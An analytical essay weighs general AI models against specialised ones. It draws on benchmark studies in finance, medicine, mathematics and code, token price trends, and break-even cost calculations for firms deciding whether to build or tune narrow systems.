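Barnett expected nearly all important AI systems to be modified versions of a few base models, which only a few companies could afford to build. He thought a company that used a hundredth of the leader's computing power to train its models would have almost no customers. His forecast would be wrong if narrow models trained from scratch took over much of the work, or if many companies could build competitive general models. It would be partly wrong if firms mostly used general models as sold, with instructions but no tuning, because he expected running costs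 to push them towards specialised versions.

Drexler's reassessment is harder to test. He advised readers to look at the services that AI provides rather than at how developers implement them. If one chatbot that translates, summarises and writes code counts as several services, his model fits ChatGPT as well as it fits a thousand separate programs. His older claim that a single general agent would offer little that a set of services couldn't is still testable. But in 2023 he thought such agents would probably appear anyway, which weakens the claim as a forecast of adoption.

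Advocates of generality were right about the cost of building language systems, since teaching each one language from the beginning would be very expensive. But if tuned or distilled models end up handling most requests, advocates of specialisation could still be right about the cost of running them. The case for building on general models is weaker outside language, and Drexler expects systems for designing proteins, generating images and controlling robots to keep using varied designs and training methods.

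The shared origin of narrow products matters mainly for safety. Barnett thought that having so few developers would make the technology easier to control, which would roughly offset the risk of flaws shared by many products. A critic replied that the few large models, with their many identical copies, already looked more like one unified system than like Drexler's services.

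## Whether specialised systems do the work better

Garfinkel says that specialised systems often outperform general ones, which implies that the quality term qᵢ in the break-even formula is usually positive. Shah expects large systems trained end to end to win at most tasks, which implies that qᵢ is usually negative, at least where those systems are also general. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers have directly compared specialised and general systems many times, especially in medicine.

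### Finance and medicine in 2023

Bloomberg, the financial data company, built one of the first large language models for a single industry. The model had 50 billion parameters and was trained on a mixture of general text and financial documents that the company had collected over forty years. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that it did far better than existing models on financial tasks, but the comparison did not include GPT-4, which was released the same month the paper was published.

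Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested GPT-4 on eight sets of financial text. GPT-4 had not been tuned for finance and worked only from instructions, usually with a few solved examples. They compared its scores, out of 100, with BloombergGPT's published scores and with those of the best small model trained or fine-tuned for each test.

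| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Best small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judge the tone towards one aspect of a story | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Judge the tone of tweets about a share | 72.1 | not tested | 72.0 |
| Classify headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Find the names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
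| Identify how two named parties are related | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
| Answer questions that need arithmetic | 78.0 | not tested | 68.9 |
| Answer such questions in a conversation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT, which was trained on forty years of financial documents, on four of the five tests they shared. On the fifth, finding names in text, an older general model called GPT-NeoX did as well as BloombergGPT. Bloomberg's financial data therefore gave it no lasting lead on these tests. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done better because it was larger.

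The small models roughly tied with GPT-4 at judging tone and beat it on three of the other tests by 9 to 26 points. Each of those three requires labels that follow particular conventions, such as 22 types of relation between companies and people. A general model's training covers what "positive" and "negative" mean, but not where the people who labelled the examples drew the line between two types of relation. GPT-4 won the tests that require reasoning, but on the arithmetic questions it only matched the small model until Li and colleagues told it to reason step by step.

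The small models' advantage also depended on having training examples similar to the task. The best system for finding names scored 82.7 when trained on similar agreements, but the same kind of system trained on general text scored 17.2, well below GPT-4 with no examples.

The leading specialised model in medicine at the time was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, compared it with GPT-4 on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. On MedQA, which imitates the American medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5, and GPT-4, shown the same five examples with every question, scored 81.4. With this simple method, GPT-4 was behind on seven of the nine sets, level on one and ahead on one by a tenth of a point.

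They then tried a more elaborate method, which they named Medprompt:

1. Search a store of solved questions for the five most similar to the new one.
2. Show GPT-4 those five, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier. The store keeps only reasoning that led to the right answer.
3. Ask the new question five times, shuffling the answer choices each time, and take the most common answer.

Better prompting raised GPT-4's score on MedQA to 90.2%. GPT-4 then beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine test sets and tied on the other. So which model looked better depended on how much work the researchers put into prompting GPT-4. The prompting method isn't specific to medicine, and it raised scores by about as much on exams in law, accounting and other subjects. But it needs a stock of solved questions in the same format as the new one, which a doctor with an unusual patient doesn't have.

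Nori and colleagues work at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. They could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the exam questions during training, but they found no sign that it had memorised them, and in earlier work it had done similarly well on licensing questions behind a paywall.

### Assistants for doctors

The leading systems now get nearly the same scores on medical exams. In a Chinese-language test from November 2026, ten systems answered 319 questions about medical guidelines, and each got at least 311 right (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*). Recent comparisons therefore use open-ended questions, and doctors often judge the answers. Several of these comparisons include OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors that looks up medical literature before it answers.

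OpenEvidence did much worse than ChatGPT in a German study of breast cancer treatment plans. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared a general system, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, with two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which the European Union has certified as a medical device. In August and September 2025, each system wrote plans for 20 invented patients. Seven breast cancer specialists ranked the plans without knowing which system had written them, and put ChatGPT's first in 135 of 140 rankings. ChatGPT's average ratings were between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 on every criterion, including safety, while the medical systems averaged between 2.3 and 2.9.

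General models also did better in a disputed American study described in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 questions from public tests, with AI models grading the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on those tests, so the team added 100 real questions from doctors. Physicians graded those answers blind, and the general models did better again.

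OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest, because the team had earlier asked for access to OpenEvidence's system for a medical AI of its own. Oermann stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

Within weeks, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in June 2026, and the general models had web search. In their own specialties, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written each one. The table shows each system's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, when the doctors saw the answers without citations.

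| System | Accuracy | Usefulness in care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors. However, Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company, agreed the plan with it in advance, and have published the questions and ratings. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. OpenEvidence still led among doctors without an account, though by a smaller margin.

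Where the questions came from may explain much of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real questions from a version of ChatGPT that doctors used at work. Each kind of system therefore did better on questions that its own users had asked. If doctors already send each question to the tool that suits it, both results can be right. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

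Length probably affects the ratings as well. In the German study, ChatGPT's answers averaged 927 words, and the medical systems' averaged 322 and 419. In the American survey, GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last on every measure. Every system in that survey, including GPT-5.5, won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Doctors may be rewarding thoroughness, or they may find it hard to mark down a long answer. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

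Zhao and colleagues found that even two medical systems can have quite different strengths. In one part of their test, the question states the clinical problem and supplies the facts. In another, the system has to work out what is wrong from a real laboratory report. The table shows the percentage of available points that five of the ten systems earned.

| System | Built for medicine? | Problem stated | Laboratory report only |
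|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | Yes | 65.8 | 37.4 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | No | 45.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No | 44.8 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3 | No | 44.2 | 34.5 |

Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence took the top two places overall, but OpenEvidence led Kimi K3 by only 0.3 points. Some marks were for naming a source that supports the answer, which suits OpenEvidence, a product built around citations. Zhao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems as a class, because they tested only two and reached OpenEvidence through its website, unlike the other systems.

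### What tuning adds

A product such as OpenEvidence differs from ChatGPT in its model, search, instructions and answer length, so comparing them can't show what specialised training contributes. Comparing a tuned model with the general model it came from is more informative. Google made MedGemma by adapting its general model Gemma 3 to medicine, so the two can be compared in this way.

In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. MedGemma, a version of Gemma tuned for medicine, did better than Gemma when both worked from memory. When both received the source material, neither human experts nor AI judges found a significant difference. The tuning apparently improved what MedGemma remembered, so a firm could get much of that benefit by attaching the right documents.

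*Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on photographs of wounds they had not seen before. MedGemma did no better than plain Gemma 3, while ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, ahead of all the specialised models. Tuning a model for a specialised field can even make it worse at that field. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model understood medical jargon less well than the original and was more overconfident about it.

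Tuning seems to help with classification and with particular kinds of image. *PsychiatryBench* found that MedGemma beat nearly all general models at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on drawing up treatment plans and 87.7% on linked questions, where the best general models reached about 96%. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, written by MedGemma's developers, reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialised models had a similar advantage on the kinds of image they had trained on, but that general models often caught up after modest tuning on local examples. For a hospital with its own labelled scans, a general model that it tunes itself may be the best buy.

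Many specialised models are also built on old general models. Most of the medical models in *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on clinical text, trailed general ones, partly for this reason. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found a similar result, but cautions that it doesn't show that medical tuning fails, because the models also differed in generation and size. Political scientists have had the same problem with ConfliBERT, which researchers pre-trained on text about political conflict when the best general alternative was BERT, a model that had learned from about 3.3 billion tokens. General models have since learned from far more text, and *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) recommends that political scientists tune the latest general model instead of building a new one for their field every few years.

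Specialised models have their clearest lead where answers must fit a fixed scheme. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a model tuned to sort sensitive documents into 51 subcategories. It beat leading general models by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 7.4 points on real documents. Tuning improved the original model's choice of broad category by 8.7 points and its adherence to the permitted subcategories by 29.2 points, so it helped mainly with following the scheme. GPT-5 sometimes invented its own subcategories. Software that forces a general model to choose from a list might close some of the gap.

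Materials research is a more surprising case, because the work is far from routine. *FrontierMat* (2026) contains research problems about new materials, on which GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model, scored 53.7% in October 2026. *FrontierMat* also reports that tuning raised the score of a small open model, with 35 billion parameters, from 36.7% to 55.4%. The difference between the tuned model and GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of error, so the two are level on this test. The tuned model's makers also wrote the test, which gives it an advantage that would not carry over to a customer's work.

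### Mathematics and code

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provides results on new problems every year. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems, and AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Together they finished one point short of a gold medal, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports.

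In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think both reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language. *Aristotle* (2025) describes OpenAI's as a general reasoning model and Google's as fine-tuned for mathematics. Two formal systems also reached that standard on the 2025 problems: the Aristotle system, which combines informal reasoning with Lean, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover. Anthropic has since reported full marks for Claude Opus 5, a general model, on the 2026 contest, although *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) notes that this score comes from Anthropic's own grading procedure.

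*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a program that makes a model repeatedly check and revise its proofs. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than they solved unaided. The program is specialised for proofs, but it works with whichever general model the user chooses.

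Specialised training still matters for formal proofs. *LEAP* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of 60 olympiad-style problems, and on the easier ones it produced a valid Lean proof only 20% of the time. An older Gemini model scored 55.2% on the same problems when it could write in ordinary language. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better when asked to translate a proof into Lean, so writing the formal code seems to be the obstacle.

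Aristotle's developers point out that checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard for a person as writing one, whereas a computer can check a Lean proof. This matters to anyone who can't judge a proof themselves. A mathematician might be happy with a general model's proof, while an engineer who needs a guarantee that software is correct would prefer a formal system, even one that solves fewer problems.

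Programming has a similar built-in check, since developers can run code to see whether it works. General models led there in the summer of 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* puts Claude Opus 5 first for designing web pages, Claude Fable 5 for changes across a whole code base and GPT-5.6 Sol for command-line work. People also use all three for many other things. The same analysis finds that Sol alone averaged 97.6% of the best score on each of 14 tests of various kinds, so always picking the best model for each test would gain only 2.4 points.

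Much specialisation happens while a developer is making a general model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, designed the training of its Kimi K3 model around tests of agents that write code and search the web. General models may do so well at mathematics and programming partly because computers can check the answers. A developer can then give a general model as much practice as it likes, which makes a specialist's labelled examples less useful. A computer can't automatically check a law firm's judgement about which clauses are risky, so the firm's past decisions remain useful training data. These rankings don't show whether a small model tuned on one company's code would beat a leading general model on that code.

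### Work that isn't text

Some narrow systems do work that language models aren't designed to do, so comparing their quality makes little sense. A chatbot can read a protein's make-up as a string of letters, but AlphaFold 3 uses it to predict the positions of the protein's atoms in space. A weather model starts from temperatures, winds and pressures around the globe, far more data than a person could paste into a chat window. A self-driving car has to respond to several video streams within a fraction of a second. A general assistant could explain a forecast or write software to plot it, but it would get the forecast itself from a weather model.

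Tables of numbers are an intermediate case. GPT-4 did well on questions about the tables in company reports, which are short enough to read as text. But a bank that wants to predict which of a million borrowers will default needs to find a statistical pattern across all the records, and a general assistant would normally do this by writing and running a program that trains a narrow model.

Medicine has many specialised models for data of this sort. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, argue that general models should work alongside them and call in a doctor when the evidence is uncertain. On three clinical decision tasks, their combination beat both general and specialised models working alone. They were testing their own design, but the result is consistent with a general system calling narrow tools.

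### Unequal comparisons

The developer of a specialised product usually has more reason to tune its own system than to tune its rivals' systems. DR. INFO, a medical assistant, scored 0.68 on the hard part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, while GPT-5 scored between 0.40 and 0.46. But as *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) acknowledges, DR. INFO could search medical literature and GPT-5 could not. The comparison of the two products is fair only if a buyer would use GPT-5 with search turned off.

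Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search but few medical instructions. Nori and colleagues had gained nearly nine points on MedQA from better prompting alone, so a hospital that wrote careful instructions for Claude or Gemini might find that OpenEvidence's lead was smaller. Comparisons can also be biased against OpenEvidence. The German study removed all citations before the specialists read the answers, although citations are part of what a doctor gets from OpenEvidence.

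Companies also replace models faster than researchers publish tests of them. Freudenberg and colleagues ran their tests by mid-September 2025 and published in July 2026. By then Feng and colleagues had already tested GPT-5.5 and a later version of OpenEvidence. A buyer can't tell from the German study which of today's systems would do better, because both the general and specialised systems have changed since.

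A firm can avoid many of these problems by testing both systems on its own work, but it needs a large sample. Suppose a general assistant makes serious mistakes in 6% of a firm's translations and a narrow system makes them in 4%. If each translated 300 letters, they would make about 18 and 12 such mistakes, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The firm would need to check roughly 2,000 letters from each system to detect the difference reliably. Yet if each mistake takes a minute to fix and the clerk costs $30 an hour, two fewer mistakes per hundred letters save 1 cent per letter, more than the 0.8 cent the narrow system saved in running costs in the earlier example.

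## Whether specialised systems are cheaper, and for how long

The earlier examples used an invented figure of 0.8 cent for what a narrow system saves on each letter. At recent list prices, many general models can translate the whole letter for less than that. The real saving depends on which general model the firm would otherwise use, and it lasts only until a successor to that model does the job as cheaply as the narrow system.

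### What a thousand letters cost

Suppose a letter and a short instruction take up 500 tokens, and the translation another 500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, puts the median price at under $0.50 per million tokens in early 2026. Companies charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Figures in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) on what programming agents spend at the Kimi K3 model's list prices imply that output tokens cost five times as much. With that ratio and an input price of $0.50 per million tokens, translating a thousand letters costs $1.50.

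Other general models cost much more or much less. Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or $0.30 per thousand letters. In router tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 cost about 25 times as much as Gemini 3.7 Flash. As a rough guide, a leading model at 25 times the median price would cost $37.50 per thousand letters.

The narrow alternative is a small open model that the firm tunes and runs on a rented chip. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, a study of what it costs to automate visual work, put a modest cloud chip at $0.34 an hour, or about $3,000 for a full year. They also priced a "bare-bones" project in which data and computing are free and the firm pays only a small engineering team. Building the system costs $165,000 and maintaining it costs about $123,000 a year, which together come to $159,000 a year when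 spread over five years at the study's 5% discount rate.

The table shows how many letters a year a firm would need before the tuned model became cheaper, first counting only the cost of the chip and then adding the cost of the engineers.

| General model | Cost per 1,000 letters | Break-even, chip only | Break-even, chip and engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading (estimated) | $37.50 | 79,000 letters a year | 4.3 million |
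| Median price, early 2026 | $1.50 | 2 million | 108 million |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | $0.30 | 10 million | 540 million |

These break-even volumes are rough. They are probably too low in the lower rows, because one modest chip could not translate a hundred million letters a year and large customers often get discounts on list prices. A firm that already employs suitable engineers might spend far less than $159,000 a year, which would lower all the volumes.

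Which general model the specialised system is compared with matters more than any of these corrections. A large company that would otherwise use a leading model could save money with a tuned one. But if a cheap general model translates the letters well enough, only a supplier such as DeepL has the volume to justify a separate system.

Better work can still make the tuned model worthwhile at lower volumes. If it saves 1 cent of a clerk's correction time per letter, its advantage over the median-priced model rises from $1.50 to $11.50 per thousand letters, and the break-even volume falls from 108 million letters a year to 14 million. At today's prices, this small difference in quality is worth several times the general model's running cost.

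Tuning also saves money by shortening prompts, but this saving has shrunk because providers now charge less for text they have already processed and stored. In the tests of programming agents, this cached text made up about 90% of the tokens at the lowest thinking effort but only 27% of the spending, because it cost a tenth as much as fresh input. A shop that sends the same 1,800-token refund policy with every question could now pay roughly what 180 fresh tokens cost. Over half of the agents' spending went on output, so a tuned model has to cost less per output token, or write less, to save much.

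### What it costs to customise a system

Translation is a favourable case for general models because they learn languages in their original training. Work that needs examples from one firm or one trade costs more to automate, and *Beyond AI Exposure* gives the most detailed estimate of that cost. The Brookings article and its bakery example are based on this study.

Svanberg and colleagues searched the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and found 414 tasks in American businesses that a computer vision system might do, such as checking that a tray contains the required items. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be and what it would cost to collect another example, and got about nine answers per task. They then estimated the price of a system as accurate as the worker, built by fine-tuning a general vision model.

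Engineering was the largest fixed expense. The engineering figures for every task came from one case study of a forecasting system, which cost $1.77 million for a six-month project and $243,000 a year for maintenance, or about $2.9 million in present value over five years. The firm also has to buy data, and the amount it needs rises steeply with the accuracy required. Running costs are minor, since one modest chip can classify nearly 14,000 images a second.

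Visual tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming. At these costs, firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate 0.4% of pay, or 23% of the exposed wages, the figure Brookings reports. Changing one assumption at a time, such as cutting engineering costs to a fifth, never raised that share above 33%. Even the bare-bones project, with free data and computing, raised it only to 49%. Much of the work is small tasks spread across small firms, and the wages at stake in each are less than the cost of a few engineers.

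Sharing a system among firms makes far more difference than making it cheaper for one of them. On its own, a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. The 88% share that Brookings gives for shared systems is the study's figure for one system per task across the whole country. Most of the gain comes from sharing within a single industry.

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that suppliers would reach that scale soon. A system that finds broken bones in x-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans, firms may refuse to share the images a supplier needs, and salespeople have to win customers one at a time. They expected automation to spread more through falling costs than through shared services.

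The study compares narrow systems with workers, not with general systems that need no tuning, so it can't show that narrow systems are cheaper than general ones. It also predates today's general models. The exposed work that didn't justify a custom system, 77% of the total when measured by pay, may be the largest opportunity for general models, because the cost of building them has already been paid. The small bakery could photograph its ingredients and ask an assistant whether they look spoiled. The running cost would be trivial, but the baker would have to find out whether the answers were reliable.

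Svanberg and colleagues thought it unlikely that general models would entirely displace specialised ones, for two reasons. The first was that developers of general models would lack some of the data firms need. For example, a manufacturer in one case study wanted software to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no developer would have pictures of every firm's parts. The second was that progress in general models might slow as training became more expensive. The first reason is still a good one, though a firm with a short catalogue might now include it in its request to a general model. The second has held up less well, at least in language, where general models have overtaken several specialised ones. Svanberg and colleagues had expected language models to transfer between settings better than vision models, and firms to have more text than images to tune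 them with.

Members of the same research group have since revised the estimate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, assume a firm can automate part of a task and leave the rest to a worker. Despite this added flexibility, their estimate for firms acting alone is lower, at 10.8% of exposed pay. The table gives the shares at three scales.

| Who shares each system | Exposed pay worth automating, 2024 study | Exposed pay worth automating, 2026 study |
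|---|---|---|
| One firm | 23% | 10.8% |
| Firms in the same narrow industry group | most of the national gain | 96.7% |
| The whole country | 88% | 99.6% |

In the 2026 estimate, over 99.99% of firms would automate no visual work on their own. Li and colleagues also show why high accuracy is expensive. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, a small training run let the system replace 80% of the worker's effort. Using four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times larger raised that only to 91%. With 500 possible answers, the small run replaced 35% and the larger one 75%. A narrow system is therefore cheapest to build for work that sorts things into a few categories.

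Like the earlier study, this one doesn't compare narrow systems with general models. Li and colleagues excluded very large models on the grounds that most industrial vision tasks are simple yes-or-no checks. The two studies are good evidence that firms will rarely build narrow vision systems for themselves and will more often buy them from suppliers that serve many customers. They provide much less evidence about how such a supplier would fare against a general model that reads images.

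### Which prices are falling

The break-even volumes above hold only until prices change. Every study of the price of general AI finds that it is falling by some measure, but estimates of the decline range from 7% to more than 90% a year, largely because the studies hold different things constant.

Prices have fallen most slowly for models already on sale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses more than 21,000 posted prices for models that process text and code, and finds that existing models became only about 7% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers mostly improved value by launching better models at similar prices. Zhu estimates that the price per token, adjusted for the models' capabilities, fell by about 40% a year.

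That figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. When Zhu excluded six benchmarks that may have leaked into models' training data, the central estimate fell to about 29%, and the interval included zero. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the price records. Zhu found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Studies that track the cheapest model able to reach a fixed level of performance find that prices fall much faster. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens that newer models use. It estimates that the price of a given score fell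 by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the annual fall at a factor of 13. According to Zhu, that estimate uses the cheapest combination of model, thinking setting and token budget for each level of performance.

A buyer gets something like the faster rates by always moving to the cheapest adequate model, but almost no saving by staying with the same one. To move, the firm has to test the new model on its letters and perhaps rewrite its instructions, so it pays part of the set-up cost Sᵢ again.

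Prices also fall at different rates for different kinds of work. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7, or about 41%. Routine jobs such as sorting complaints, which narrow systems usually do, probably resemble the easier end. For these jobs, 40% a year may be a better guide than the better-known figures, although a science test is an imperfect stand-in for office work.

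List prices can also mislead. Zhu notes that enterprise discounts are mostly confidential and that subsidised prices may be far from suppliers' costs. If such a subsidy ended, a firm that had dismantled its own system would have to pay the higher price.

### Why cheaper tokens can leave a task no cheaper

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and newer models often use more tokens. Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 500 tokens to answer a question, so the answer costs 0.5 cent. Its successor costs $1 per million but uses 6,000 tokens for the same question, mostly for intermediate reasoning. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the answer now costs 0.6 cent.

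Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of any given score fell, the cost of running the newest leading models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task directly but could not establish whether it had risen or fallen. One of the paper's three series rose by about 36% a year, another more than doubled, and the third fell by about 38%, and all three were consistent with no change. The main obstacle was that the company Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model uses per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that the same counts applied in earlier months. In the November version of the paper, Zhu withdrew a result on task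 prices from the first version.

Bills often rise because people are asking for harder work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that many of the tasks models have recently become able to do inherently take more steps, and that the cost of those steps recurs with every use. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also attributes the rise to longer tasks. It estimates that leading models complete the hardest tasks they can do for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this ratio has not increased as the models have improved.

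The two trends therefore affect different buyers. A firm that translates the same kind of letter every year can choose a model that doesn't reason at length, so it benefits from falling prices. A firm that gives an agent longer and longer projects may see its bill rise, but a narrow system could rarely take over a whole project. Narrow systems could still take over a project's repetitive steps, as Belcak and colleagues propose, and larger bills would make that more worthwhile.

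### How long a cost advantage lasts

Computer buyers faced a similar choice long before language models. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, 2021) models the choice between general and specialised chips. A general chip runs any program, and its maker spreads the design cost over many buyers. A specialised chip is faster at one kind of work, but far fewer buyers share its design cost. General chips also keep improving, so a buyer who waits can get some of the extra speed without specialising.

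In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a specialised chip is worthwhile when its market is large, its speed advantage is large and general chips improve slowly. They argue that improvement in general chips has slowed enough to push more users towards specialised ones. This leaves fewer buyers to pay for better general chips, which slows their improvement further.

The part of the model that concerns time carries over easily to AI. If a narrow system costs 1/k as much per use as the general one, and the general one gets cheaper by a factor of f each year, the advantage lasts

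T = ln k / ln f years

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that the narrow system's own running cost stays the same. Take k = 10, the smaller advantage that Belcak and colleagues claim for small models.

The table applies four of the measured trends. The last column gives a firm's undiscounted five-year cost of translating 10 million letters a year with a leading general model, if the first year costs $375,000. The bare-bones narrow system would cost about $794,000 over the same period.

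| Trend in the general system's cost | Fall per year | How long a tenfold advantage lasts | Five-year bill for the general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models already on sale (Zhu) | 7% | 32 years | $1.63 million |
| Price per token, adjusted for capability (Zhu) | 40% | 4.5 years | $865,000 |
| Given benchmark score, lower estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80% | 1.4 years | $469,000 |
| Given level of performance (Epoch AI) | 92% | 0.9 years | $406,000 |

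The narrow system is much cheaper on the first row and slightly cheaper on the second. On the other two it is cheaper only in the first year, when it saves $84,000. In the second year, the general model would cost the firm $75,000 or less, while maintaining the narrow system and renting its chip would cost $126,000. The firm would do best to drop the narrow system after twelve months, and if the system took six months to build, it would have lost half of its useful life by the time it was finished.

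A specialised model can lose its lead in quality as quickly as its cost advantage. BloombergGPT lost its lead when GPT-4 arrived. A small model matched GPT-6 Astra on *FrontierMat* in October 2026, but by 17 November Epoch AI was reporting on tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model might not be better at materials research, but the small model's owner has to repeat the comparison every few weeks.

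AI differs from the chip model in several ways, and most of them make specialising less risky. A company that tuned an open language model can tune its successor, reusing most of the examples and tests it has already paid for, whereas a company that designed a special chip in 2005 could not turn a 2007 general chip into a better one with a little more work. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that open models trail the leading ones by a few months to a year, so narrow systems can follow general progress with a short delay. The cost of keeping up is then the cost of retuning, which may be much less than that of the original build.

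Developers of general AI also depend less on keeping every customer than makers of general chips do. In Thompson and Spanuth's account, users who switch to specialised chips stop paying for general ones. Many narrow AI products run on a general model or are distilled from one, so their makers still pay a general developer. The spiral they describe would therefore be weaker in AI, although it could still start if firms moved most of their routine work to free open models.

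The analogy with special chips is also weaker for the size of the advantage. A special chip can be far faster because its circuits suit one kind of arithmetic. A narrow language model is cheaper mainly because it is smaller, and a general developer can sell a smaller model too. The cost advantage, k, is therefore much lower against a small general model than against a leading one, and it may be less than 1 if the firm's own chip sits idle for most of the day.

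The model currently fits AI least well on the speed of general progress. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that the cost of computing would fall by 22% a year, and even Zhu's cautious estimate for AI is a faster fall. If the flat prices of early 2026 lasted for several years, the condition for specialising would hold, and more firms would find a tuned AI model worth building.

### When AI agents build the narrow systems

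Better general models also make narrow systems cheaper to build, much as Drexler expected automated AI research to do. An agent that can write code can do most of what the engineers in the bare-bones project do. If agents cut the engineering cost by 90%, the break-even volume against a median-priced model would fall from 108 million letters a year to about 13 million. If engineering were free, it would fall to the 2 million in the chip-only column.

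An agent can sometimes cut costs further by writing an ordinary program. Suppose a firm asks its assistant every day to copy invoice numbers from a standard form into a table. The assistant could write a short script that does this without calling a model. The general system would then have built a narrow replacement for itself that costs almost nothing to run. This works for jobs that follow fixed rules, but not for jobs that need judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's letter is a complaint.

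Checking a specialised system is harder to automate than building one. A reliable test of one system requires checking roughly 2,000 letters. If a clerk who costs $30 an hour needs three minutes for each letter, the test costs $3,000, as much as a year's rent of the chip, and the firm would have to repeat it whenever it retuned the model. An agent could do the checking if the firm trusted its judgement. But when Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

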